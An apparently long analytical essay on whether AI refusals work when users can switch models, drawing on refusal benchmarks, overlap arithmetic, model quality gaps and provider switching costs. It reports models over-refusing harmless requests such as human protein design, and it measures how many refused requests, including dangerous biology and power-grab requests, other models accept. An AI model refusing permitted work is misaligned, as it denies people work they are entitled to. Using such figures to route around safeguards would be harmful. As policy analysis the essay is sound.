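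Neither LMSYS-Chat-1M nor WildChat can show how often users switch to another company's model after a refusal. LMSYS-Chat-1M covers models from several companies, but its published data have no user identifiers, so researchers cannot follow a person from one model to another. WildChat includes hashed IP addresses that allow researchers to follow users, but it covers only OpenAI's models. A site that offered several companies' models and tracked its users could measure switching on the site, but it would miss people who opened a separate app or did the work by hand.

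### A study that could tell them apart

To find out how refused requests end, researchers would need to follow people instead of accounts. They could recruit volunteers who agree to share their conversations from every AI service they use, at work and at home. Ojewale and colleagues designed a browser extension that other researchers can adapt to services besides ChatGPT, but participants choose which conversations to submit. An extension that collects conversations automatically would be better here, because people may not think to report a task they abandoned after one message.

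When a model refused, the software would ask what the person was trying to do and whether they still needed it, then ask a day later and a week later how the task had ended. The answers would show who gave up and who did the work themselves, while the conversation records would confirm any switch to a rival. Following up matters because some substitutes take days to arrange and because, as Tang and colleagues found in interviews, people may change their minds about whether they wanted the task done. Researchers would also have to report refusals by policy separately from statements of inability.

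The study would need to be large, because refusals are rare in ordinary use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that they made up about 2.5% of sampled replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat. If the true fraction of users who give up is 40%, estimating it to within about 3 percentage points takes roughly 1,000 refusals, and more if many come from the same people. At a refusal rate of 1%, that means collecting 100,000 replies. The 36 students in Ammari and colleagues' study averaged about 290 messages each over a little more than a year, so the study would need around 340 similar students, followed for just as long. The rarity of refusals also helps explain why the two-week pilot found no policy refusals.

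Such a study would measure how requests end and how long the substitutes take. It could not compare the substitutes with the answers the chatbot would have given, but an experiment could. Volunteers would do their everyday work through a research app, knowing that it would occasionally refuse a harmless request at random. Each time, the app would generate and save an answer before showing the refusal. Graders could later compare the saved answer with whatever the volunteer ended up using, without knowing which was which. The experiment would give all three parts of the formula for the replacement share.

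Kireyev points out that experiments on refusals usually raise an ethical problem, because some users must receive answers to risky prompts that the model would otherwise refuse. Experiments that refuse harmless requests avoid this problem. They waste some of the volunteers' time, but the app could save each answer and release it after the task, and researchers could exclude urgent requests.

The experiment would have its own limitations, since people planning serious harm are unlikely to volunteer, and volunteers who know that some refusals are random may take them less seriously. It would probably also overstate how easy it is to find a substitute. If an app refuses to reformat a table, almost any other model will do it, but a request that one company's model refuses on policy grounds may well be refused by another company's model too.

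## Do other models accept what one model refuses?

When tests send the same requests to many models, some models refuse far more often than others. A user who can use any of them will often find one that accepts. How often this happens depends on the kind of request, which models the user can access, and whether the strict models refuse the same things.

### The spread on identical requests

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent 19 models 141 prompts asking for help with protein design, five times each. The prompts came in sets of three that described the same kind of task but changed the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and one from the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins. All the prompts read like legitimate research. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6,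 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

A separate set of 15 prompts were requests for practical help in making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. Any well-designed model should refuse them.

| Model | Human proteins | Most controlled pathogens and toxins | Plainly harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
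| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

When Claude Opus 4.7 refuses a biologist's harmless request, the biologist therefore has plenty of alternatives, including an older Claude. The previous version, Opus 4.6, accepted 23 of the 141 prompts that Opus 4.7 usually refused, and the reverse never happened. Almost all of the 23 concerned human proteins. While Anthropic keeps Opus 4.6 available, users can switch to it without changing provider.

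A model that accepts a request does not always complete it. On the most controlled targets, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17% of the time, but 64% of its responses were partial answers and just 16% complied in full. Counting only refusals would therefore overstate how fully Gemini can replace Claude on these prompts.

Refusal rates also depend on the background instructions a model receives. When Weidener and colleagues varied the wording of these instructions for five of the models, refusal rates changed by 27 to 87 percentage points for the three from outside Anthropic and by less than 7 for the two Claude models. The same rival model might therefore refuse a request in one application and accept it in another.

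### Plainly dangerous requests

The most capable models mostly agree in refusing the worst requests, as one might expect given that OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid help with weapons. Seven of the 19 models tested refused the plainly harmful biology prompts every time, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Moonshot AI. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused them almost every time.

Models outside this group refused far less often. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini refused about one attempt in ten, although GPT-5.5 refused them all. These figures show only whether a refusal phrase appeared near the start of the response. They don't measure whether the permissive models' answers would have been useful to an attacker, and a weak model's answer may be worthless.

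Other tests had similar results. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades companies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, giving Anthropic and OpenAI an A-minus, Google a B-minus, DeepSeek a D and Mistral an F. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that every model it compared refused more often on risky topics than on others, but to different degrees.

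Models also agree more about refusing some kinds of harmful request than others. Among the 16 models that Li and colleagues tested on harmful prompts, non-compliance averaged 95% for violent crimes and 47% for specialised advice, which covers subjects such as medicine and law. Even the most permissive model complied with only 38% of all the prompts, and the strictest with 8%. A user with a plainly criminal request would therefore have had to try several models or reword it.

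### Politics, surveillance and unjust rules

Whether a model refuses a political request can depend on the country where it was developed. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would help a state influence public opinion abroad. All but one of the Chinese-developed models had compliance rates 55 to 78 percentage points lower when asked to promote factually based claims critical of China than when asked to promote matched harmless claims. A user who meets such a refusal can probably replace the model easily if they can access one developed in another country.

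In biology, by contrast, the developer's region did not predict refusals. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 are both Chinese, but Kimi was the strictest model in the panel and DeepSeek was one of the most permissive. A rule such as "try an American model" may therefore work for one subject but not another.

Models refuse some contested requests at a high rate on average. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Lazar (2026) wrote cases in which a user wants to get around a rule that is unjust or absurd, was imposed by an illegitimate authority, or ought to allow an exception. Models refused 75.4% of these requests. Most responses engaged with why the rule might not deserve obedience, but models often declined anyway. Such a high average suggests that the user's second choice may well refuse too, although it can't show whether different models refuse the same cases.

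Comparisons on surveillance are harder to find. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) covers only one company's chatbot, so it doesn't show what rivals would do. According to the paper, refusals might be inconsistent because a request to build part of a surveillance system can look like ordinary programming or data analysis, which a filter trained on overtly harmful language may not catch. The paper also warns that a response can include refusal language and still give substantial operational help, in which case the user doesn't need a substitute. Providers can add limits by contract, as OpenAI did in its agreement with the Pentagon.

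### Requests for power

Most of the evidence on requests that concentrate power comes from one study. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent such requests to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. They knew of no earlier evaluation that had done this. They sent each model 192 requests of each type, once each.

In the study, a request counts as a power grab when the user can gain power only by taking it from somebody else. In one example, a person who has just finished a doctorate wants help becoming the sole official in charge of the access terms for a national research archive. Any change to those terms now needs a vote of all the archive's contributors.

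Models refused an average of 23.6% of requests for help with power grabs. They refused 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power without any gain to the user, and 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense. The refusal rate for power grabs rose with the number of people who stood to lose power, from 13.8% for one individual to 41.3% for a whole society.

Refusal rates again differed widely between models. Grok 4.3 refused 53.1% of requests to help with power grabs, Claude Sonnet 5 28.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 21.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, 2.6%. Martorell and colleagues found no clear difference in refusal rates between American and Chinese models.

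These requests are fairly mild, since none mentions a harmful or illegal method. The models also ran with reasoning switched off, and switching it on reduced refusals in a preliminary test of eight models. Models might well refuse more often, and agree more closely with one another, if asked to help with an illegal seizure of power.

The housing office is asking for decisions that no person will check, rather than advice on gaining power. The closest test repeats the same requests with a user who claims to be an AI agent. In one example, control of the archive's access terms would pass from a vote of its contributors to a machine. On requests where the two versions could be compared, models refused 21.8% of power grabs in the original version and 29.7% when the user claimed to be an AI agent. They still helped the supposed agent about 70% of the time.

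None of these comparisons tests whether different models would remove a human reviewer from a routine decision. This is a serious gap because such requests are much more common in ordinary office work than requests to take over an archive, and providers' rules on them differ. Until someone runs that test, we can only guess how many models would send out the office's repair list unreviewed. Based on the rates for power grabs, I suspect most would agree to some version of it, but the tasks are too different to estimate a figure.

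### Whether models refuse the same requests

Refusal rates alone do not tell a user how likely a second model is to accept. Suppose that five models each refuse 80% of a certain kind of request. If their refusals are independent, meaning that one model's refusal says nothing about the next one's, the fraction that all five refuse is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

If the five models refuse exactly the same requests, all five refuse 80%. Correlated refusals, which tend to fall on the same requests, usually put the true figure somewhere in between. A simple way to model this is to suppose that the models all decide alike on a fraction *c* of requests and independently on the rest. With *n* models that each refuse a fraction *p*, the fraction that all of them refuse is:

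c × p + (1 − c) × pⁿ

With five models, a refusal rate of 80% and *c* at one half, this comes to 56%.

Few studies measure how often models refuse the same prompts. *FalseReject* (2025) compared models on prompts that sound alarming but are harmless. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of the prompts that Claude refused. A user who switched from one to the other after a refusal would therefore have avoided a second refusal only about a quarter to a third of the time. When the more permissive DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen2.5-32B refused a prompt, other models also refused it more than 80% of the time. These models are now old, and the overlap could be higher on dangerous prompts.

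Some models refuse different kinds of tasks. In the protein-design tests, DeepSeek R1's refusals correlated negatively with those of every Claude model, between −0.23 and −0.33. Claude tended to refuse design work. R1 rarely refused, and nearly all the requests it did refuse were for scripts to analyse biological data.

Martorell and colleagues found that models that refuse more of one type of request also refuse more of the others. This shows that some models are stricter in general, but it doesn't show that different models refuse the same requests. They plan to publish their verdict on every response, which would let anyone calculate the overlap.

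### The most permissive model sets the limit

The fraction of requests that every model in a group refuses can't be larger than the fraction that the most permissive model refuses. Refusal rates therefore limit how much the group can block, even without data on which requests the models refuse in common.

Of the 192 power grabs, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 55 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused 5, so Gemini accepted at least 50 (91%) of the 55 that Claude refused. These counts don't show whether the smaller model's advice is as good as Claude's.

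Without Gemini, the share of power-grab requests that all the remaining models refuse depends on how much their refusals overlap. If Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused independently, all three would refuse only about 3% of these requests. If the other two also refused every request that GPT-5.6 Sol refused, the figure would be 21%.

When models refuse most requests, it matters less whether they refuse the same ones. On the most controlled pathogens and toxins, Claude Opus 4.7 refused every time, GPT-5.5 refused 87.7% of the time and Grok 4.20 refused 81.7%. All three would refuse between 69% and 82% of requests, depending on how much their refusals overlap, so a user who tried each model once would get past at most 30.6% of Claude's refusals. If Gemini 3.1 Pro is added, at most 17% of requests would be refused by every model, and adding Mistral Large 3 lowers that limit to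 less than 1%.

This ceiling assumes that the user can and will try every model. An office worker may have access only to the two models their employer has approved, so a third model's refusal rate is irrelevant to them.

### What one more refusal adds

Suppose that a fifth model has been accepting all of 100 requests and now starts to refuse 80 of them. Users try every model before they give up. How many requests the change blocks depends entirely on the other four:

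| What the other four models do | Requests newly blocked |
|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 |
| Each refuse 80%, independently | 33 |
| All refuse the same 80 | 80 |

In the first case, users lose some time and perhaps some quality because of the new refusals, but they can still find a model that accepts each request. In the last case, the fifth model was the only one still accepting those 80 requests, so once it refuses, users can no longer get them done by AI.

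If the models refuse independently, the other four all refuse 41% of the 80 requests, which gives the 33 in the table. If users try only one other model, 64 of the 80 remain refused. The replacement share therefore depends on how many models users try as well as on the models themselves.

Now suppose that three models refuse the 80 requests and two models, from different developers, accept them. If only one of those two developers began refusing, it would block nothing, because users would go to the other. The replaceability argument is therefore correct for each developer acting alone, but if both refused, they would block all 80 requests.

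### Safety frameworks that respond to rivals

Some companies have written a version of this reasoning into their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs once it reaches dangerous levels of capability. The relevant clauses cover cases where a rival releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to reduce its required safeguards in that situation. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has arisen and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

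The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. If another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that this would add little to the risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government for regulation. Both companies revise these documents, so the versions in force in December 2026 may differ.

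Clauses like these let a company refuse less because a rival is more permissive. This can give more people access to dangerous help, because a permissive rival rarely replaces everything that a strict company refuses. Suppose a company refuses dangerous requests from 100 users, and 60 of them then get what they want from the rival. If the company relaxes its safeguards because the capability is "already available", it also serves the 40 who had given up. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but applying it properly would require estimating how many users give up, which nobody has measured.

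The requirement to stay stricter than the rival limits how far standards can fall, because two companies that both follow it can't keep undercutting each other. A third developer that has made no such promise can still lead both to lower their standards towards its own, and the biology tests suggest that several developers could do this.

These clauses cover only the safeguards against severe harm. A company that wants its model to start ranking boiler repairs without review can change its usage policy regardless of what its rivals are doing.

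## How much worse is the substitute's work?

A refusal can still have an effect if a second model accepts the request but does the job badly. The formula for the replacement share accounts for this with the relative quality *q*. Nobody has measured *q* on refused requests, so the best evidence is how models compare on ordinary tests.

### How far apart the models are

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index in November 2026 with 65, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The company covers OpenAI's current models in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and Google's in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

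| Model | Developer | Index score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 61 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 | 6 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 | 8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 | 19 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | 21 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | 29 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 32 | 33 |

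The Kimi and GLM scores date from late October, and some other models' scores have changed by a point since then. Fable's score includes some work by a weaker Anthropic model, which takes over when a safeguard blocks a request. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of index tasks for the earlier Fable 5.

If Claude refuses a request, the user will probably try ChatGPT or Gemini first, and would give up only 3 or 4 points. If ChatGPT refuses, the user might even get better work from Claude. The gap can vanish on coding. Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 on a separate index of coding agents, while Fable 5.2 scored 58 and cost more than twice as much per task.

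The gap is much larger for users who want to avoid every provider's filters and contracts. They need an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The best one in the table is Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its developer released it for download in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A downloaded model can still refuse, and an earlier Kimi was the strictest model in the protein-design tests.

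### What an index gap says about one task

Kimi's index score is 0.71 times Fable's (46 against 65), but this ratio is a poor measure of how much worse Kimi's work is, because it depends heavily on which tests go into the index. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October, it scored 55 on the previous version, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It was 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and 2 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Four days later, Artificial Analysis replaced or revised several of the tests. On the new version, Kimi was 12 points behind Opus and 11 behind GPT-6 Astra, although none of the three models had changed.

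The new index also leaves out a lot of easy work. One of its tests began as 70 research-level physics questions. Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt, since those no longer separated the best models. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Kimi 45%. If both models also solved the 30 dropped questions, they would score 84% and 69% on the full set, and the gap would shrink from 27 points to 15. Users' requests aren't filtered this way, and many are easy.

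A model with a lower total score can still be the best at a particular kind of task. When Artificial Analysis launched the new index, six models each led at least one of the nine tests. Kimi scored highest on a test of command-line work, with 67%, but it scored only 37% on a set of difficult expert questions, compared with 68% for Opus. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found a similar split using another set of tests from the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, but lost to it on software by 164 to 167. A user who knows which rival is good at the refused task will get better work than the totals suggest.

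Two models with nearly equal scores on the same test may still succeed at different tasks. On a test of scientific computing, GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of the tasks and Opus 59%. From these totals, Opus could have completed anywhere from 35% to 94% of the tasks that GPT-6 Astra completed. The true share is probably closer to 94%, because hard tasks tend to be hard for every model, but calculating it would require the results for each task.

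### Small differences grow over long tasks

Models increasingly work as agents that carry out many steps in a row. If a task has *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, its chance of finishing without an error is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

chance of success = pⁿ

Suppose the first model gets 99% of steps right and the substitute gets 97%. The last column shows the substitute's chance of success divided by the first model's. This ratio is *q* for a task that is worthless unless every step is right.

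| Steps in the task | First model succeeds | Substitute succeeds | Relative quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 0.98 |
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 37% | 5% | 0.13 |

Almost nobody would notice the difference on a single step, but after 34 steps the substitute is half as likely as the first model to succeed, and after 100 steps about an eighth as likely.

This calculation assumes that an error on one step doesn't make an error on another more or less likely, and that nobody repairs errors. Neither assumption is quite true. A model's errors may be concentrated in certain tasks. In the extreme case, the substitute gets every step wrong in 3% of tasks and every step right in the others. It still gets 97% of steps right on average, but it finishes 97% of the 100-step tasks instead of 5%.

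Agents also check their own work. If both models catch and fix half of their errors, the first model's success rate on 100 steps rises to 61% and the substitute's to 22%, which raises *q* from 0.13 to 0.36. A substitute that fixes two-thirds of its errors does as well as a first model that fixes none.

Tests of hacking ability suggest that the gap widens on longer tasks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. On short, narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a Claude model that was four months old. On longer exercises, where the model has to work its way through a simulated network, it matched a Claude model that was seven months old. These results cover only one model in one field, but the comparison is more convincing than most because the same model did both kinds of task.

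A person can make up for much of a weaker model's unreliability by checking its work. Suppose somebody checks the substitute's work after every ten steps and has it redo any stretch that contains an error. Each stretch succeeds 74% of the time, so ten stretches take about 14 attempts on average. The substitute then finishes the 100-step task with about 36% more machine work, plus the checker's time. This requires the checker to recognise every error, which is realistic for a program with good tests but much less so for a new scientific procedure.

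### Routine work and the hardest work

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and recommends Fable for tasks that are difficult, complex or long. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* similarly offers Astra for the hardest projects and the much cheaper Sol for everyday work. These sources are a reviewer's impression and marketing, but OpenAI has a commercial reason to persuade customers that they need its most expensive model, so its recommendation of Sol for ordinary work is somewhat credible.

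Sorting repair reports is ordinary work of this kind. An office could receive 300 reports a week, but each is a separate decision, so a mistake about one roof does not affect the ranking of the next. To use invented figures, a model that sorts 99% of the reports correctly misplaces three a week and one that sorts 97% correctly misplaces nine, which makes *q* about 0.98. For the same reason, a weaker model can draft a stack of letters almost as well as the leader. However, this average does not reflect how serious each mistake is. One of the six extra misplaced reports could be about a gas leak, and an office that cannot tolerate any such mistake would need a better model or a person to check the sorting.

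Whether the steps depend on each other matters more than how many there are. On the scientific computing test, a task counts only if every part of the result passes. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34%, and most open-weight models scored below 10%. Kimi could therefore complete at most 54% of the tasks that GPT-6 Astra completed, and a model that scored 10% could complete at most 16% of them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says the Fable models can carry out days-long tasks that earlier models could not sustain. If so, an older model would be nearly useless as a substitute on such tasks.

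For routine work, then, almost any model that accepts the request will replace the one that refused, and the poorer quality of its work will do little to protect the people it could harm. The town's repair list is one example. A refusal to write a persuasive letter or build a simple database of people's names would also lose most of its effect once the user found a model that accepted.

For long and difficult work, how much worse the substitute's work is depends on which other models refuse. A user whom Claude refuses loses little if GPT-6.2 Astra accepts, but has to use a weaker model if all the leading ones refuse. That is roughly the situation for plainly harmful biology requests, which the most capable models mostly refuse. It may also be the situation for hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British institute and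 its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest leading models.

The weaker model may still be good enough to do harm. Safety depends on whether the substitute can do the dangerous task at all, and how far it trails the leading model doesn't determine that. If a cyberattack needs only the skill that the best models had last winter, a model eight months behind can carry it out. A refusal remains effective only for tasks that the strict models can do and the permissive ones can't.

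### People as substitutes

A person could also do the refused work, and for a small, routine job this is often practical. Suppose a clerk takes a minute to read and rank each of the week's 300 repair reports. The job would take five hours and cost $150 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, where a token is usually a word or part of one. If the same job takes 100,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens, it would cost 70 cents.

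The clerk costs about 200 times as much, but $150 a week will not stop a housing office from ranking its repairs. The tenants don't have to wait either, if the clerk ranks each day's reports as they arrive. Refusing this job mostly changes who does it and what it costs, which may be the purpose of the refusal, as the earlier example showed.

By the same arithmetic, human labour is a worse substitute when the volume is large. A government that wanted to read and rate a million private messages a day, at a minute each, would need about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts, at a cost of $500,000 a day. A model would do it for about $2,300 a day, at the same price per item as the repair reports. Few governments would hire that many people, and some of those hired might object to the work or talk about it. If every suitable model refused, human labour would replace very little of the output,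 even though any literate adult can read and rate a single message.

People are also a poor substitute for the model on long expert tasks, mainly because they are slow. Fable 5.2 averages 44 minutes and $26.54 per task in the Intelligence Index. The index does not record how long people take, but if we guess that a specialist charging $100 an hour would need two working days, the fee would be $1,600, about 60 times as much. The client would also have to find an available specialist first.

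When a model refuses chores such as filling in forms or updating customer records, the user usually does them instead. OpenAI advertises in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model can do many time-consuming personal tasks faster than the user can. In OpenAI's simulations of harder computer work, however, it scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. A user who has to book their own appointment after a refusal loses some time but still gets the appointment.

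People do not necessarily produce better work than a second-best model. One test of realistic office tasks compares results in pairs and converts the wins and losses into Elo points, with human performance fixed at 1000. GLM-5.2 scored 1524 (Artificial Analysis, *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model*, 2026), and Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 in July (Artificial Analysis, *Opus 5*, 2026). Under the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer GLM-5.2's work to the human's about 95% of the time, and Opus 5's work to GLM-5.2's about 87% of the time.

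The judges are AI models, which may favour the kind of polished document that AI models write. They also see only the finished work, so they can't credit a clerk for remembering that a tenant has a newborn baby. Even with a generous allowance for these limits, the ratings suggest that an office replacing a frontier model that refuses a task may now get better paperwork from a free, downloadable model than from its own staff.

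### How quickly substitutes catch up

Researchers often express the gap between open and closed models as a lag in months, counted from when a closed model first reached a given score to when an open-weight model matched it. Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026, a gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.

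Other estimates of the lag range from about three to ten months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months when the test questions were public, but eight to ten when they were private. This is probably because developers can train or tune their models on public questions. If so, the larger figure is a better guide to the lag on a user's own unpublished task.

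If only the leading closed model can do a task today, these figures imply that a downloadable model should be able to do it in roughly four to ten months. Closed rivals can catch up much sooner. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's best model ranked tenth on the Intelligence Index on 3 September. Eight weeks later, after the change of tests, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first, although Google had so far given it only to selected users. By mid-November both Anthropic and OpenAI had passed it.

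The price of a given level of ability falls as well. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and by 17 November its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's index score of 57 at about 15% of the cost per task. Open-weight models are also getting smaller. In August, Willison noted that Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), scored within one point of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. A smaller model needs less hardware, so more people can run it without a provider's permission.

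A refusal by all the leading companies can therefore delay a hard task rather than prevent it. Suppose a research group wants a difficult piece of software that will be useful only for the next two years, and no available substitute can write it. If a capable open-weight model that accepts the request arrives after six months, the group loses a quarter of the software's useful life, so the remaining effect is 0.25. If the group needs the software within three months, the remaining effect is 1.

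Meanwhile, the leading models also improve and become able to do tasks that no open-weight model can yet do. The effect of refusing any one task fades within months, but at any given time, the only good substitute on some tasks is another leading company's model.

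## What does it cost to move to another provider?

A user who wants one refused task done rarely has to switch providers. They can use another model for that task, whereas switching would mean getting everything that already worked to work again with the new provider.

A rough calculation suggests when refusals would justify migrating. Suppose taking a refused request to another provider takes two minutes, and moving all of one's work takes five hours. Migrating saves time only after 150 refusals, and only if the new provider would have accepted all of those requests. At a refusal rate of 1%, roughly the rate in the public chat logs, a user would reach that point after about 15,000 replies. This would take more than fifty years at the pace of the students who shared their ChatGPT histories.

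A biologist who works on human proteins would reach that point much sooner, after about 200 requests, because Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of such requests in the protein-design tests. Refusals should therefore cause a few specialists whose ordinary work looks dangerous to switch providers, while nearly everyone else stays.

The housing office is somewhere in between. It needs a new repair list every week, and its usual model would refuse each time. The office would set up an account with a second provider once, then send the job there every week and keep using the first provider for its letters and minutes.

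### Most customers have one main model

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, analysed how businesses use models through OpenRouter and through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The share of Azure firms that used several models in a given month, which economists call multi-homing, grew from about a quarter in mid-2023 to almost half in mid-2025. Most of these firms still put over 90% of their use on one model, though a substantial minority gave a second model at least 15%. Demirer and colleagues think most firms were trying out other models rather than relying on different models for different jobs.

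These figures are a poor guide to how often customers send refused requests to another model, even though they may suggest that customers are stuck with one. If a firm's main model refuses 1% of its requests and the firm sends all of those to a rival, the main model still handles 99% of the work. In the Azure data, this firm would look like one that had tried a second model out of curiosity. Customers could therefore replace every refused answer without visibly changing any provider's market share.

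The Azure data also count models rather than providers, so a firm that uses two OpenAI models counts as multi-homing. They cover only usage on Azure, so a firm that uses one OpenAI model there and Claude through Amazon appears to use only one model. Azure sold mostly OpenAI's models at the time, so the data may miss many customers who already had access to a rival.

Customers have stayed with their main model even when a rival was cheaper and scored higher on a coding test. In spring 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 per million input tokens and scored 73% on the test, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 and scored 60%. Yet Fradkin found that Claude was the most popular model in both of the coding apps he examined, with Gemini a strong second. New Sonnet models drew their users mainly from older Sonnets, but Demirer and colleagues still saw substantial use of Claude 3.7 after Claude 4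 Sonnet came out.

Fradkin suggests that the tests may miss qualities that programmers value, that some customers may prefer the brand, or that coding tools may work better with Claude. A user who took a refused task to Gemini got a worse result if Claude did better work than the tests indicated, but lost little except the time it took to switch if habit kept customers with Claude.

There is some evidence that customers stay with a seller out of habit, even when others offer the same model. On OpenRouter, several companies often sell access to the same open model at different prices. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one of these sellers raises its price by 10%, its sales fall by only about 10%, although its customers could get the identical model from another seller through the same account. But sellers differ in speed and reliability, and OpenRouter's software picks the seller for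 some customers, so the estimate is only suggestive.

For much of the work on OpenRouter, users would have lost little quality by switching. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on an index of ability that runs from 0 to 1, but about nine-tenths of the tokens went through models that scored 0.6 or less. The models used for programming averaged 0.51, and those used for translation averaged 0.32. Someone who chooses a mid-range model for translation can find plenty of others at that level.

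### Users who leave and come back

*State of AI* grouped OpenRouter's users by the month in which they first used a model and counted how many were still using it later. Most groups shrank quickly. Users who first used Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were among the most likely to stay, and about 40% of them were still active after five months.

The study's explanation is that each of these models was the first to solve some problem its early users had, and that those users then built their systems around it and had little reason to rebuild them for a later model. This is plausible, but staff at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote the study without access to any prompts, so they could not check what the users were doing. The figures also understate customers' loyalty to companies, because a user who moved from Claude 4 Sonnet to a newer Claude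 counts as having left.

Some users left DeepSeek's models and returned two or three months later. *State of AI* suggests that they had tried the alternatives and found that DeepSeek suited them better. On a marketplace like OpenRouter, one account gives access to hundreds of models, so a user whose request is refused can try a rival and easily switch back.

### Moving between open and proprietary models

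Customers who do switch tend to choose a similar kind of model. In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) studied how use responded to price over 27 weeks, from August 2025 to February 2026. He divided the market into open models and proprietary ones, which only their owners and partners can offer. Because individual models' prices rarely changed, he grouped each provider's models into flagship, mid-range and budget products.

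When the price of one product rose by 10%, use of another product in the same group rose by about 1.3% on average, while use of a product in the other group rose by less than 0.1%. Substitution was about 15 times stronger within groups than between them, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 49.

If users respond to refusals as they do to prices, most people who leave Claude over a refusal will go to a company like OpenAI or Google. Those companies' models will often accept a mild request that Claude refused, but the leading proprietary models mostly refuse plainly harmful ones too. Customers seldom move to the kind of model that is most likely to accept harmful requests, or that users can modify to accept them.

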